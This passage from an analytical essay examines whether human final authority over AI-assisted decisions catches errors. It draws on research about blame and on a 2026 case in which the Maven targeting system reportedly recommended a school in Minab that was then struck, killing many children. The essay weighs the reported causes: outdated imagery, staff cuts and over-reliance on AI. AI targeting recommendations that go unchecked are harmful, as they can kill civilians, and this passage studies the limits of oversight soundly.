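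Some evidence also supports the worry about blame. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI companies, health systems or regulators. The researchers thought that responsibility shifted "unduly" to doctors because people assumed doctors controlled how the technology was used.

The best reply to Green is that final authority has purposes other than raising average accuracy, such as letting people contest decisions. If some of OQ's data was wrong, as she claimed, she needed someone who could hear her complaint and change the result. That person would be better placed than an employee who checks every score, because a complaint identifies a doubtful case and adds information the algorithm lacked.

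A court can also require a human decision-maker to give reasons, which it cannot require of software. And a person can respond to circumstances that the system's designers did not foresee or include, such as when a caller clearly describes the abuse of a child to whom the system gave a low risk score.

This reply is a good reason to keep people who have the power to change a decision. It does not show that they will catch the AI's routine mistakes, though agencies often present human oversight as a way to do so. It is also unfair to hold employees accountable without giving them the time and information to decide differently. Green's demand for evidence therefore still applies, at least where an agency relies on its staff to catch errors.

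### The Minab school strike

The most disputed recent case comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting and intelligence platform built on Palantir software. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people may have reviewed targets at the same time or in advance.

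On that first day, two missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's report of 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

Bloomberg also spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline goes further than these findings by mentioning only AI.

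Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's LLM Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

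Amodei's statement and the reported findings are compatible, because a human may have approved the strike and still relied too much on the AI. We can know who had final authority without knowing how closely that person examined the target.

If the reported findings are right, this one case is enough to show that human approval does not always stop a catastrophic mistake. It also suggests problems to look for elsewhere, such as old data and too few staff to check it.

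The case can't show that the people involved trusted Maven too much. Nobody has published what they thought of it, and an officer who distrusted the system might have approved the target because there was no time to check. The organisation may also have relied on Maven too much, if it cut the staff who would have done the checking. We also don't know whether analysts working without AI would have spared the school, since they might have used the same outdated images.

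We also can't calculate an error rate from a single disaster. Journalists investigated this strike, but the public has no comparable record of the targets that reviewers rightly rejected. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar strikes planned with and without Maven.

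The US military has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An AI check could catch this kind of mistake if it used newer images, but if it used the same outdated ones, its agreement would add almost no new evidence.
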